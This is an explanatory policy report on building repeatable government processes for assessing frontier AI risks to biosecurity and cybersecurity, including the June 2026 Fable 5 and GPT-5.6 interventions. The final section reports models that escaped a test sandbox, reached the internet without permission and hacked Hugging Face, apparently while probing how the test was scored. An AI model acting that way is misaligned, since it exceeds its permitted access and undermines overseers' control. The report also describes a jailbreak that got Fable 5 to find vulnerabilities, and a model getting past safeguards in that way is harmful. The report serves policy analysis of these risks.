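# Repeatable Government Processes for Assessing and Mitigating AI Risks to National Security and Biosecurity

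## What makes a government's risk assessment repeatable

A government's risk assessment is repeatable if it has a fixed trigger, test protocol, decision rule, record and revision schedule, so that it treats similar models alike whoever is in office. Governments have begun to test frontier models for abilities that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. In the United States, this testing relies on voluntary agreements with developers, and as of May 2026 no published rule specified how officials should respond to a worrying result. In June 2026, two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, both asked the US government to replace case-by-case intervention with a repeatable process.

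### The two fears

Making and releasing a pathogen has usually taken money and specialist skill, but an AI model that explains the work and corrects mistakes along the way could bring it within reach of a small group without the training. In a November 2024 commentary, the research organisation RAND described this as lowering the competency threshold for terrorist groups and rogue individuals, though it judged the help that models gave at that date to be marginal. Melissa Hopkins warns in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* that some specialised models trained on biological data could also increase the maximum possible harm, for instance by designing a pathogen that escapes existing medical countermeasures. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) points to significant bottlenecks between designing a pathogen and producing a live one, and treats DNA synthesis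 as the critical chokepoint.

The worry in cybersecurity is that AI could make attacks faster and more numerous. Software contains flaws, called vulnerabilities, that can let an attacker take over a machine or read its data. Finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it has been slow work for skilled people, but a model that does both automatically could attack many targets at once. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws first, so a government that restricts a model also withholds a defensive tool. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of its Mythos Preview model because of the model's skill at identifying and exploiting vulnerabilities. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), that announcement was a major reason the White House returned to safety measures.

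### What testers measure

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, regardless of what its safeguards let users do. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, checking who holds an account, and monitoring use. Testers assess capabilities separately because safeguards can fail, and the model would still have those capabilities. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed in October 2023, made the same distinction. It counted a model with dangerous capabilities as a "dual-use foundation model" even if its developer supplied it with safeguards.

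How much a test finds depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability through tools, prompting, extra training or more computing time. A model that fails a task on one attempt without tools may solve it with a code editor and ten tries. The National Security Memorandum that Biden issued in October 2024 addressed this for nuclear risks by directing the Department of Energy to test a model without significant modifications and also, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow body of examples (AGORA, *National Security Memorandum on AI*, 2024).

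Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. A model can score highly on a virology exam and still give little uplift if its users would have found the answers in a textbook.

A threshold is a stated level of capability or computing power at which a review or safeguard is required. Pre-release access means government testers get a model before customers do. This timing matters most when developers publish a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), because nobody can recall the weights once others have copied them.

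### The five parts

The trigger determines which models the government reviews. The protocol specifies the tests and the conditions under which testers run them, including how they elicit the model's capabilities. The decision rule specifies what follows from the results. The record preserves the settings, the scores and the reasons for the decision. The revision schedule sets dates by which officials must revisit the other four parts.

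Suppose two companies finish models A and B, which are equally good at finding software flaws. The government has its own set of 100 test tasks. Its process covers every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and allows tools and ten attempts at each task. Any model that solves 50 or more tasks must go through a staged release, in which vetted users get it before everyone else. Officials file the results and review the process every six months. A and B each solve 60 tasks, so both get a staged release. The table shows what can happen to the two models when one part of the process is missing.

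| Missing part | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An official reads about A in the press and asks to test it. Staged release. | Nobody asks. B goes on general sale untested. |
| Protocol | Testers allow tools and ten attempts. A solves 60. Staged release. | Other testers allow one attempt and no tools. B solves 35. General release. |
| Decision rule | A solves 60, and the official in charge finds that alarming. Staged release. | B solves 60, and her successor finds it tolerable. General release. |
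| Record | A solves 60. Staged release, but nobody files the reasons. | B's developer claims that A went on general sale with the same score. Officials cannot check, and give way. |
| Scheduled revision | A's training passes the computing threshold. Staged release. | B arrives two years later, built by a more efficient method, and falls below the old threshold. No review. |

Some of these failures are easier to spot than others. If B escapes review, a rival will soon complain. But a missing protocol can go unnoticed for years, because both reviews produce numbers that look comparable.

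Fixed tests may miss a new kind of danger, and a developer that knows the threshold can aim to stay just below it. Officials therefore need some discretion to depart from the rules. The process can still be repeatable if it specifies who may depart from them and requires written reasons, which officials can use as precedent in later cases.

### The same result and the right result

A risk assessment is repeatable if a second run of the review gives the same result. This is hard to guarantee because a model's answers vary from run to run. A model with an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks has an expected score of 50, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 tasks, so a single run will usually score between 40 and 60. If the passing threshold is 50, two runs will produce opposite verdicts about half the time. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the spread as a share of the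 total, which helps but does not remove the problem for a model exactly at the threshold. Officials therefore need a decision rule that specifies whether to repeat the test or count a near miss as a pass or a fail.

A repeatable test is not necessarily valid, meaning that it may not measure the real-world risk it is supposed to measure. A process can therefore give the same wrong result every time. If the protocol allows one attempt and no tools, a capable model will score low on every run and officials will clear it. Each such clearance is a miss, meaning that the process passes a model it should have restricted or given stronger safeguards. A process can also overstate risk. A written biology test may return the same high score on every run when the real obstacle to a weapon is laboratory work that the test doesn't cover, leading the government to restrict a model that adds little danger.

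Keeping a risk assessment both valid and comparable across years gets harder over time. A fixed protocol keeps scores comparable, but models change, and a test that distinguished dangerous from harmless models one year may fail to do so the next. Replacing the test restores validity, but the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. The usual solution is to run both versions on the same models for one cycle, which is much easier if the government has scheduled the revision in advance and kept its earlier records.

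### The American record to May 2026

The first principle of Executive Order 14110 called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI systems before their use. The order also set a numerical trigger for reporting. Until the Secretary of Commerce defined other conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were primarily biological sequences. The lower threshold matters in practice because even a large biological model can fall well below the general one. Hopkins gives the training computation of Evo 2, the largest biological model at the time of her guide, as 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations, which is more than twenty times the biological threshold but only about 2% of the general one. The order also told the Secretary to update these conditions regularly.

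The protocol was weaker. The order used the Defense Production Act, which gives the President powers over industry for national defence, to have Commerce require companies to report their training plans, their protection of model weights, and the results of red-teaming (structured testing by people who try to make a system misbehave). Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency, wrote guidance, companies would report whatever relevant tests they had chosen to run. The reporting section had no decision rule, so no result under it, however bad, would delay or restrict a release.

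President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This ended the duty to submit safety tests to the government, which CIO Dive reports was dropped as burdensome and hostile to innovation. Some of the biosecurity work lasted longer. Following the rescinded order, the government had issued a framework in April 2024 that made agencies funding life-science research require the use of DNA suppliers that screen their orders and customers. Trump's later Executive Order 14292 renewed that funding condition, according to Hopkins. The AI Safety Institute, founded within NIST by the Biden administration in 2023, also remained in place.

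The National Security Memorandum of 24 October 2024 gave that institute and several other agencies testing work with deadlines. The calendar dates below are calculated from the number of days allowed.

| Deadline | Agency | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days (21 February 2025) | National Security Agency | Develop rapid classified testing of models' capacity to aid cyberattacks |
| 180 days (22 April 2025) | AI Safety Institute | Pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release; issue guidance for developers |
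| 210 days (22 May 2025) | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute | Draw up a roadmap for classified chemical and biological evaluations |
| 270 days (21 July 2025) | AI Safety Institute | Send the President the first of its yearly reports |
| 270 days (21 July 2025) | Department of Energy | Set up a pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests |

The institute's voluntary tests had to cover whether models could help with biological and chemical weapons as well as cyberattacks. For classified testing, the memorandum required more on cyber than on biology. It gave the National Security Agency 120 days to develop a working cyber testing capability, but for biology it required only a roadmap and a pilot project. One reason may be that other countries could mistake a classified test of weapons assistance for a weapons programme, a difficulty the memorandum told the roadmap's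 drafters to consider. The institute had already signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to FedScoop, so the yearly report was the more original element. It had to cover the findings, whether the institute had thought mitigation necessary, how well any mitigation worked, and whether the methods were adequate. The requirement to report on the methods comes closer to addressing validity than anything else in these documents. But the reports were for the President and other agencies, so the memorandum created no public record, and it still did not specify any test result that would require a model to be withheld.

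Every deadline in the table fell after the change of administration. Trump rescinded the executive order but not the memorandum, which stayed formally in force until 5 June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced it and its associated guidance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the old text outdated and a burden on the adoption of AI. The new memorandum also calls for standardised test methods, but it mainly covers AI systems that the national security agencies use, and its unclassified text does not mention biological or chemical weapons.

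On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented the change as a break with regulation "under the guise of national security", but the institute's tasks changed less than this rhetoric suggests. CAISI stayed within NIST and remained the industry's main contact for testing. It would still make voluntary agreements and lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The statement also told it to assess foreign AI systems and resist foreign regulation. A charter that the House Science Committee (2026) prepared for a January hearing describes much the same remit. The office therefore kept operating under its new name, but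 it had no power to compel developers to do anything.

The new administration then made evaluation its policy in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks in partnership with developers, and that agencies "build, maintain, and update as necessary" the tests. It also proposes that agencies and researchers meet at least twice a year to share lessons on building evaluations. The plan is firmer on biosecurity, where it would require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen sequences and verify customers. It would enforce these requirements rather than rely on suppliers' assurances.

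In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the evaluation section and observed that the plan's value would depend on later orders and agency action. Those would have to supply much of what the five parts require. The plan gives no schedule beyond "as necessary", and its evaluation provisions don't specify which models CAISI should test or what should follow from a result. Hopkins also raised a problem of validity, warning that dozens of costly biological tests could draw attention towards lesser harms. She advised CAISI to begin with the outcomes that matter most, above all pandemics, then identify the capabilities that lead to them, and only then write tests.

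Little of this was in place when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company made that decision itself, and there was no published federal threshold to check it against. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, called for a classified cyber benchmark and a review that would again be voluntary.

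## Two model releases reviewed without a settled process, June 2026

In June 2026 the government intervened in two model releases before agencies had set up the review that Executive Order 14409 called for. It cut off foreign access to a model Anthropic had released three days earlier, then asked OpenAI to limit a model it was about to launch. Both interventions concerned cyber capabilities, and officials worked out the terms of each with the company.

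### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went to the general public with the company's strongest safeguards. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch.

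Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model around its safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. The White House learned of it on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a scheduled call with officials about something else, according to two people who spoke to Fortune (2026). Senior officials, including the Treasury Secretary and the national cyber director, held an emergency meeting, according to a Politico report cited by Digital Today.

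Accounts of the next day conflict. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) described hours of talks early on Friday 12 June, in which the administration tried to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of an unspecified national security threat. The Decoder places the 90 minutes after the written order, while Politico reported a request to withdraw the models voluntarily within 24 hours.

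Anthropic received the written order from Commerce Secretary Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. He required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model, "until further notice", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited laws on technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use, but did not explain why these models needed the restriction, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Users lost access to Fable at about 10 p.m.

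Anthropic complied but disputed how serious the flaw was. Amazon's report contained one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers no advantage over tools already on sale. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate.

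The models became available again in stages. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. A source quoted by Reuters put their number at more than 100, according to LB.ua's *Влада США дозволила Anthropic надати доступ до потужної ШІ-моделі Mythos 5* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Lutnick's letter recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but did not elaborate. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* adds, from Lutnick's correspondence, that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them proactively, and to notify the government of malicious activity.

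Anthropic also trained a new classifier, an automated filter that the company says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

Sources differ on how long the restrictions lasted and how fully access was restored. The Decoder calls them a two-week ban, but the controls were in place for 18 days and Fable was unavailable for 19, from 12 June to 1 July. Two weeks is accurate only for the first organisations to regain Mythos 5. Anthropic announced in a website update dated 1 July that access to both models "is now restored", but Coleman (2026) writes in *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* that Mythos 5 is back only for a subset of US organisations.

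### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing its next model with the administration since before the Anthropic order, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Two White House offices, one responsible for cyber policy and the other for science and technology, asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios said this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The source explained that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. On 24 June, Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of government had tested and approved it.

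Altman told staff about the limited preview the same day, according to The Information. In a memo, he said the government was approving access customer by customer. Quartz (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reported that there were 20 partners.

The preview began on 26 June, the day Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for its first users. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reported that Sol, the most capable of the three versions, was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws while producing about a third as much text. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found bugs but did not build a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI placed it below the "Critical" cyber threshold in its own safety policy. The company still favoured some kind of phased release, arguing that benchmarks cannot capture every way people may use a model, but it objected to the government choosing the first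 users.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported. The preview had lasted 13 days, close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had hoped for.

### What the companies asked for

The phrase "repeatable process" comes from OpenAI's preview post, which called the limited release a short-term step while the company worked with the administration on "the cyber Executive Order framework and a repeatable process for future model releases". OpenAI did not want this kind of government access process to become "the long-term default".

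Anthropic asked for a similar process but wanted it to have more legal force. On 12 June it argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On 30 June it asked for "a durable, transparent process", with rules written into regulation and applied equally to all frontier developers.

Neither company named biosecurity in these requests. OpenAI tied its process to an order about cyber, and its post mentions biology only in test results and in a description of its misuse filters. Anthropic's post of 30 June deals with cyber throughout. Both companies had made broader proposals earlier in the month. Anthropic's (2026) policy framework covers biological as well as cyber attacks, and Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* (2026) lists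 biological weapons among the dangers for which the company wanted the government to have blocking powers. OpenAI's policy blueprint paired a stronger CAISI with a national resilience strategy for biodefence and cybersecurity, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

The narrower wording matters because a process built to satisfy the June requests could leave out biology. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Mythos 5 lacked Fable's strict biological and cyber safeguards. Choosing who could use it was therefore a biosecurity decision too.

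### The missing parts and their cost

Officials took some of the steps of a repeatable process in both cases. They saw the models, and CAISI tested Fable's safeguards. But they had no settled rules for using what they learned.

| Part | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A remark on an unrelated phone call, after launch | "Mythos-like" capability, with no public definition |
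| Protocol | Testing before launch and again during the suspension, to no published standard | A preview for officials, with no published list of tests |
| Decision rule | No public test for suspending the models or restoring them | No public test for choosing partners or ending the preview |
| Record | A letter without reasons, which the public saw through the press | OpenAI's own post and press reports of a staff memo |
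| Scheduled revision | "Until further notice" | A date that Altman hoped for |

The lack of a decision rule probably hurt Anthropic the most, because the company could not know what fix would be enough. Even after the partial clearance of 26 June, Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear which steps had satisfied the government. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI considered the old safeguards that strong, the suspension was based on a single technique, and no published rule specified how serious a single technique had to be to justify a suspension.

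Anthropic has since proposed a scale for grading jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort an attacker needs to use it in an attack, and how easily others could obtain the technique. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparisons are right. The companies drafting the scale would also be subject to it, so a government that adopted it would need to check the scores itself.

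Those comparisons also raise the question of equal treatment. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could identify the same vulnerabilities, yet GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. On 26 June, more than 100 organisations got Mythos 5 and about 20 got GPT-5.6, with no public criterion for either number.

Among customers, cyber defenders lost the most. The reported flaw concerned Fable's safeguards, which had little bearing on the vetted users of Mythos 5, but the order took Mythos 5 away from them as well. Axios reported that the withdrawal had stunted the cyber capabilities of US allies. Some of the disruption outlasted the suspension, since the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* also advises developers and their business customers to consider whether they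 need to check users' nationality.

OpenAI faced less disruption. In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read AI commentator, suggests that the first few weeks of such a delay do little harm, because other preparations take that long anyway. He adds that a staged release delays customers' access but not the company's work on its next model.

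The episode damaged the government's credibility. Its executive order had disclaimed any licensing regime for AI models, but Commerce imposed a licence ten days later. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) describes the reversal as a warning to the whole industry. House members asked Commerce about this new use of export controls in an 18 June letter, posted by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the episode strengthened the case for "AI sovereignty" by showing allies that they could lose access to a frontier model overnight.

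### Speed and discretion

The administration defends the controls by saying that it had learned of a danger in a product already on sale and had first asked for a voluntary fix. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to repair or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Officials described the controls as a last resort, according to Fortune (2026). They feared that military intelligence services in China or Russia would use the models. The testing framework did not exist yet, and an export-control letter takes effect immediately. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

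This argument has some merit, because Anthropic's comparisons show only what the jailbreak had yielded so far, and officials could not be sure on 12 June that nobody would get more out of it. Anthropic itself had warned that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. But urgency excuses only the lack of a full review. Lutnick could have given his reasons in the letter without delaying it, and urgency does not explain why the conditions for return were still unclear two weeks later.

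Critics said the government used its discretion when it should have followed rules. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the executive order gave Commerce only a consultative role in designing the tests, yet Commerce issued the ban before any of them could have run. Lawfare called for formal assessments of new models instead of phone calls from Amazon's chief executive. Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, described the approach to GPT-5.6 as "CFIUS-but-for-API-access", referring to the committee that vets foreign investments in American companies deal by deal.

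Personal relations also seem to have mattered. A source told Axios that officials disliked Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" about the release, and Axios later reported that talks went better after Tom Brown, a co-founder, took Amodei's place in them. On 19 June, a week after the refusal that Sacks described, Trump added to the confusion by saying that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

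Some observers had suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for fighting the Pentagon in court earlier in the year. The request to OpenAI weakens that theory, as Mowshowitz concedes, because it shows officials restricting a second company over similar capabilities. It doesn't explain why Anthropic received a legal order and OpenAI a request. OpenAI had briefed officials before its launch, but Anthropic had also let the government test Fable's safeguards in advance.

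## Why biological and cyber risks are assessed separately

A process modelled on the cyber interventions of June 2026 would work badly for biological risks. One office can use the same register of models, archive and revision calendar for both threats, but it needs separate tests and thresholds because a biological attack requires laboratory work before it can hurt anyone, while a cyberattack can begin as soon as someone runs code the model wrote.

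| Point of comparison | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Who could do harm with AI help | Small groups with some training; insiders; states, which gain less in relative terms | Criminals and states; agents that need little human skill behind them |
| Physical steps after the model has answered | Materials, laboratory work, production, release | Usually none |
| Speed of harm | Slow to prepare, but an outbreak can spread before officials detect it | Possibly within hours |
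| Lawful test of the full attack | No | Yes, on systems whose owners consent |
| Data from real incidents | Very few attacks | Frequent attacks |
| Repair with the same model | Indirect, through vaccines and detection | Direct, by finding and patching the flaw |
| Where supply can be controlled | Model access, DNA synthesis, laboratory equipment | Mainly model access |
| Agencies with the expertise | Energy, Homeland Security, health agencies, CAISI | National Security Agency (NSA), the cyber defence agency CISA, CAISI |

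### What each difference requires

AI helps some attackers more than others. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), distinguishes lone actors, who mainly gain information and troubleshooting, from organised groups, which can pool the skills and equipment to act on it. Insiders can bypass the checks that stop outsiders. States gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, though even a small improvement could matter more in their hands. A biological assessment should therefore report uplift separately for people at different levels of training, because an average could hide a large gain for one group.

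Human skill matters less in a cyberattack that a model can run by itself. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, the expert Christopher Covino expects autonomous agents to be good at exploiting known gaps such as unpatched software and weak passwords, which are common in utilities, hospitals and schools. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.) A cyber assessment should measure how far the model gets without human help against both poorly defended and hardened systems.

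The same evaluation score can imply different levels of risk in biology and cyber because a biological attack also requires laboratory work. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of planning a biological attack correctly and a 5% chance of then completing the physical work. If the two are independent, the overall chance of success is 1%. A model that raises the first figure to 80% raises the overall chance to 4%. If automated laboratories later raise the second figure to 20%, the same model gives the attacker a 16% chance. For a cyberattack with no physical stage, the model alone would raise the overall chance from 20% to 80%.

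A model's score on a biological evaluation should come with an estimate of the steps that remain, and officials have to update that estimate even when the model hasn't changed. Chan and colleagues recommend separate measures for finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. They find that AI has so far helped mainly with digital tasks, though they also cite an analysis arguing that researchers overstate the barrier of hands-on skill. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes the physical barriers as weakening but still important.

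Cyber reviews have to be quick because cyber harm can happen quickly. Executive Order 14409 gives the government up to 30 days with a model before its developer shares it with other trusted partners. A laboratory study with human participants would be hard to finish in that time. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a 2025 expert meeting where one participant pointed out that research shaping policy that year had been published in 2024 and used models created in 2022. A workable biological protocol would run laboratory studies continuously on models already available, then use faster tests to estimate how much more capable each new model is.

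The law also limits what biological testers can observe. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and production of biological weapons, and US law makes both a crime, so nobody may build a weapon to find out whether a model's instructions work. Testers have to use written questions, computer-based tasks and harmless laboratory work that resembles parts of the process, and they have to infer from these whether the whole process would work. Cyber testers can let a model attack a copy of a company network and watch the whole attack, although the copy may lack the defences of a live network. US computer-crime law targets unauthorised access, and a network's owner can authorise a test.

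Real incidents could help to check such inferences, but biology has few of them. *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes repeated attempts by non-state groups that had limited success. It cites the anthrax letters of 2001 as a precedent and quotes a former National Security Council official who said in 2023 that the classified record contained "fairly recent close-ish calls". Some experts take the lack of major attacks as evidence that the practical obstacles are severe, while others point to experiments in which scientists built viruses from commercially available materials. A biological threshold will depend heavily on expert judgement, so officials should record the experts' reasons and disagreements. Cyberattacks happen regularly, so officials can use them to revise a cyber threshold,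 provided investigators can establish whether the attacker used a model.

Cyber defenders often need the same capability that worries officials. Executive Order 14409 directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates patches, and CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Jam Kraprayoon of IAPS warns that access alone won't protect organisations with tight budgets and small security teams. A cyber assessment still has to estimate how much a delay would harm defenders and how quickly they could install the patches.

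Biology has no equivalent of a software patch. A model may speed up work on a vaccine, but the vaccine still has to go through trials, manufacture and distribution. The United Kingdom is investing in this kind of defence through a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to find medicines and vaccines and will also work to prevent AI from assisting with weapons development. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports £100 million of government funding for the lab and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Restricting a biological capability can still slow legitimate research, but a delay of several weeks is less likely than in cybersecurity to leave a known weakness unrepaired.

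Biology offers a control point outside the model, because DNA suppliers can screen orders and customers. The Belfer Center notes that US screening rules do not bind every private supplier. People can also bypass suppliers by using benchtop machines that make DNA. A biological assessment should therefore test whether a model helps users evade screening, since screening is the next safeguard after the model's own. Cyber has no comparable physical checkpoint, so preventing misuse depends more on who can use the model and how well its safeguards hold.

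Expertise is divided along the same lines. The order gives the cyber designation to the director of the NSA and names neither the Department of Energy nor the Department of Health and Human Services. Adding biology to the order's classified benchmark would require other agencies and a different test. The Federation of American Scientists' participants complained that responsibility for AI and biology was already fragmented across agencies, jurisdictions and companies. Separate assessments could make this worse unless one office must collect both results before a release decision.

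### How official schemes divide risk

The American scheme is the narrowest. Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order printed in the Federal Register, calls for a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. A model that is excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the designation. Theo Bearman of IAPS objects that the government could fail to spot other dangers before they materialise. He would extend the designation to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and to models that autonomously speed up AI research.

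There is a practical case for the narrow scope, since the order put agencies with cyber expertise in charge and allowed only 60 days to build the benchmark. But outsiders can't check how the government has applied that scope. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 13 October) that the resulting framework was still unpublished and that it remained unclear which models it covered.

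CAISI's broader remit includes biological and chemical weapons. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It can test a model for biological risk under a voluntary agreement, but a worrying result would not make that model a covered frontier model under the order. No published rule connects CAISI's biological testing to the order's cyber designation.

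In September 2026 six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical threats. They also agreed to prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems, which can happen without a malicious user.

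The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives that danger its own category. A summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four systemic risks that developers must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Developers must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, which gives the Code the broadest list. Evaluators still need to divide its first category before they can test it, because a laboratory task that helps them assess risks from pathogens is of little use for assessing risks from nuclear material.

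### Developers' thresholds

The leading developers also set separate thresholds for each domain. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses the labels High and Critical for both biology and cyber but defines them differently for each.

| Domain | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, chemical and biological | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use known types of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | CB-2: significant help for more capable groups to make and use novel weapons, with damage far beyond past catastrophes |
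| OpenAI, biological and chemical | High: meaningful help for novices to create known threats | Critical: help for an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completion of the whole engineering cycle without human intervention |
| OpenAI, cyber | High: removal of bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Critical: discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or new attack strategies carried out from only a broad goal |

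The biological thresholds depend mostly on who receives help and whether the weapon is already known. OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend on how much the model can do alone and how well defended its targets are. The danger of a "High" model in biology therefore can't be measured against that of a "High" model in cyber, and a government that attached the same restriction to both would be doing so only because they share a label. A company's position on one scale also can't substitute for its position on the other. For example, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview because of the model's skill with software flaws, which neither CB threshold measures.

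The result of an assessment also depends on the baseline. For its High threshold in biology, OpenAI compares a model's help with that of tools available in 2021. In its June dispute with the government, Anthropic compared the Fable jailbreak with what other current models could already do. Comparing a model with current ones shows how much danger its release adds, but if officials did this for every release, ten models in a row could each add a little danger without any of them crossing the threshold. A fixed baseline would catch the accumulated change, but it would also flag models that there is little point in restricting because equivalents are already on sale. A government process needs both comparisons and should state which one sets the threshold.

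### Agents that act without authorisation

Dividing risks into biological and cyber misuse leaves out harm that no user intended. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CNAS called it the first publicly known incident of its kind. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in an August 2026 investigation that the models seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

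The attack used cyber skills, so a good cyber assessment might have shown that the models were capable of it, but would not have shown whether they were likely to attempt it. The EU Code addresses this by requiring developers to consider a model's propensities (what it tends to do) as well as its capabilities, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

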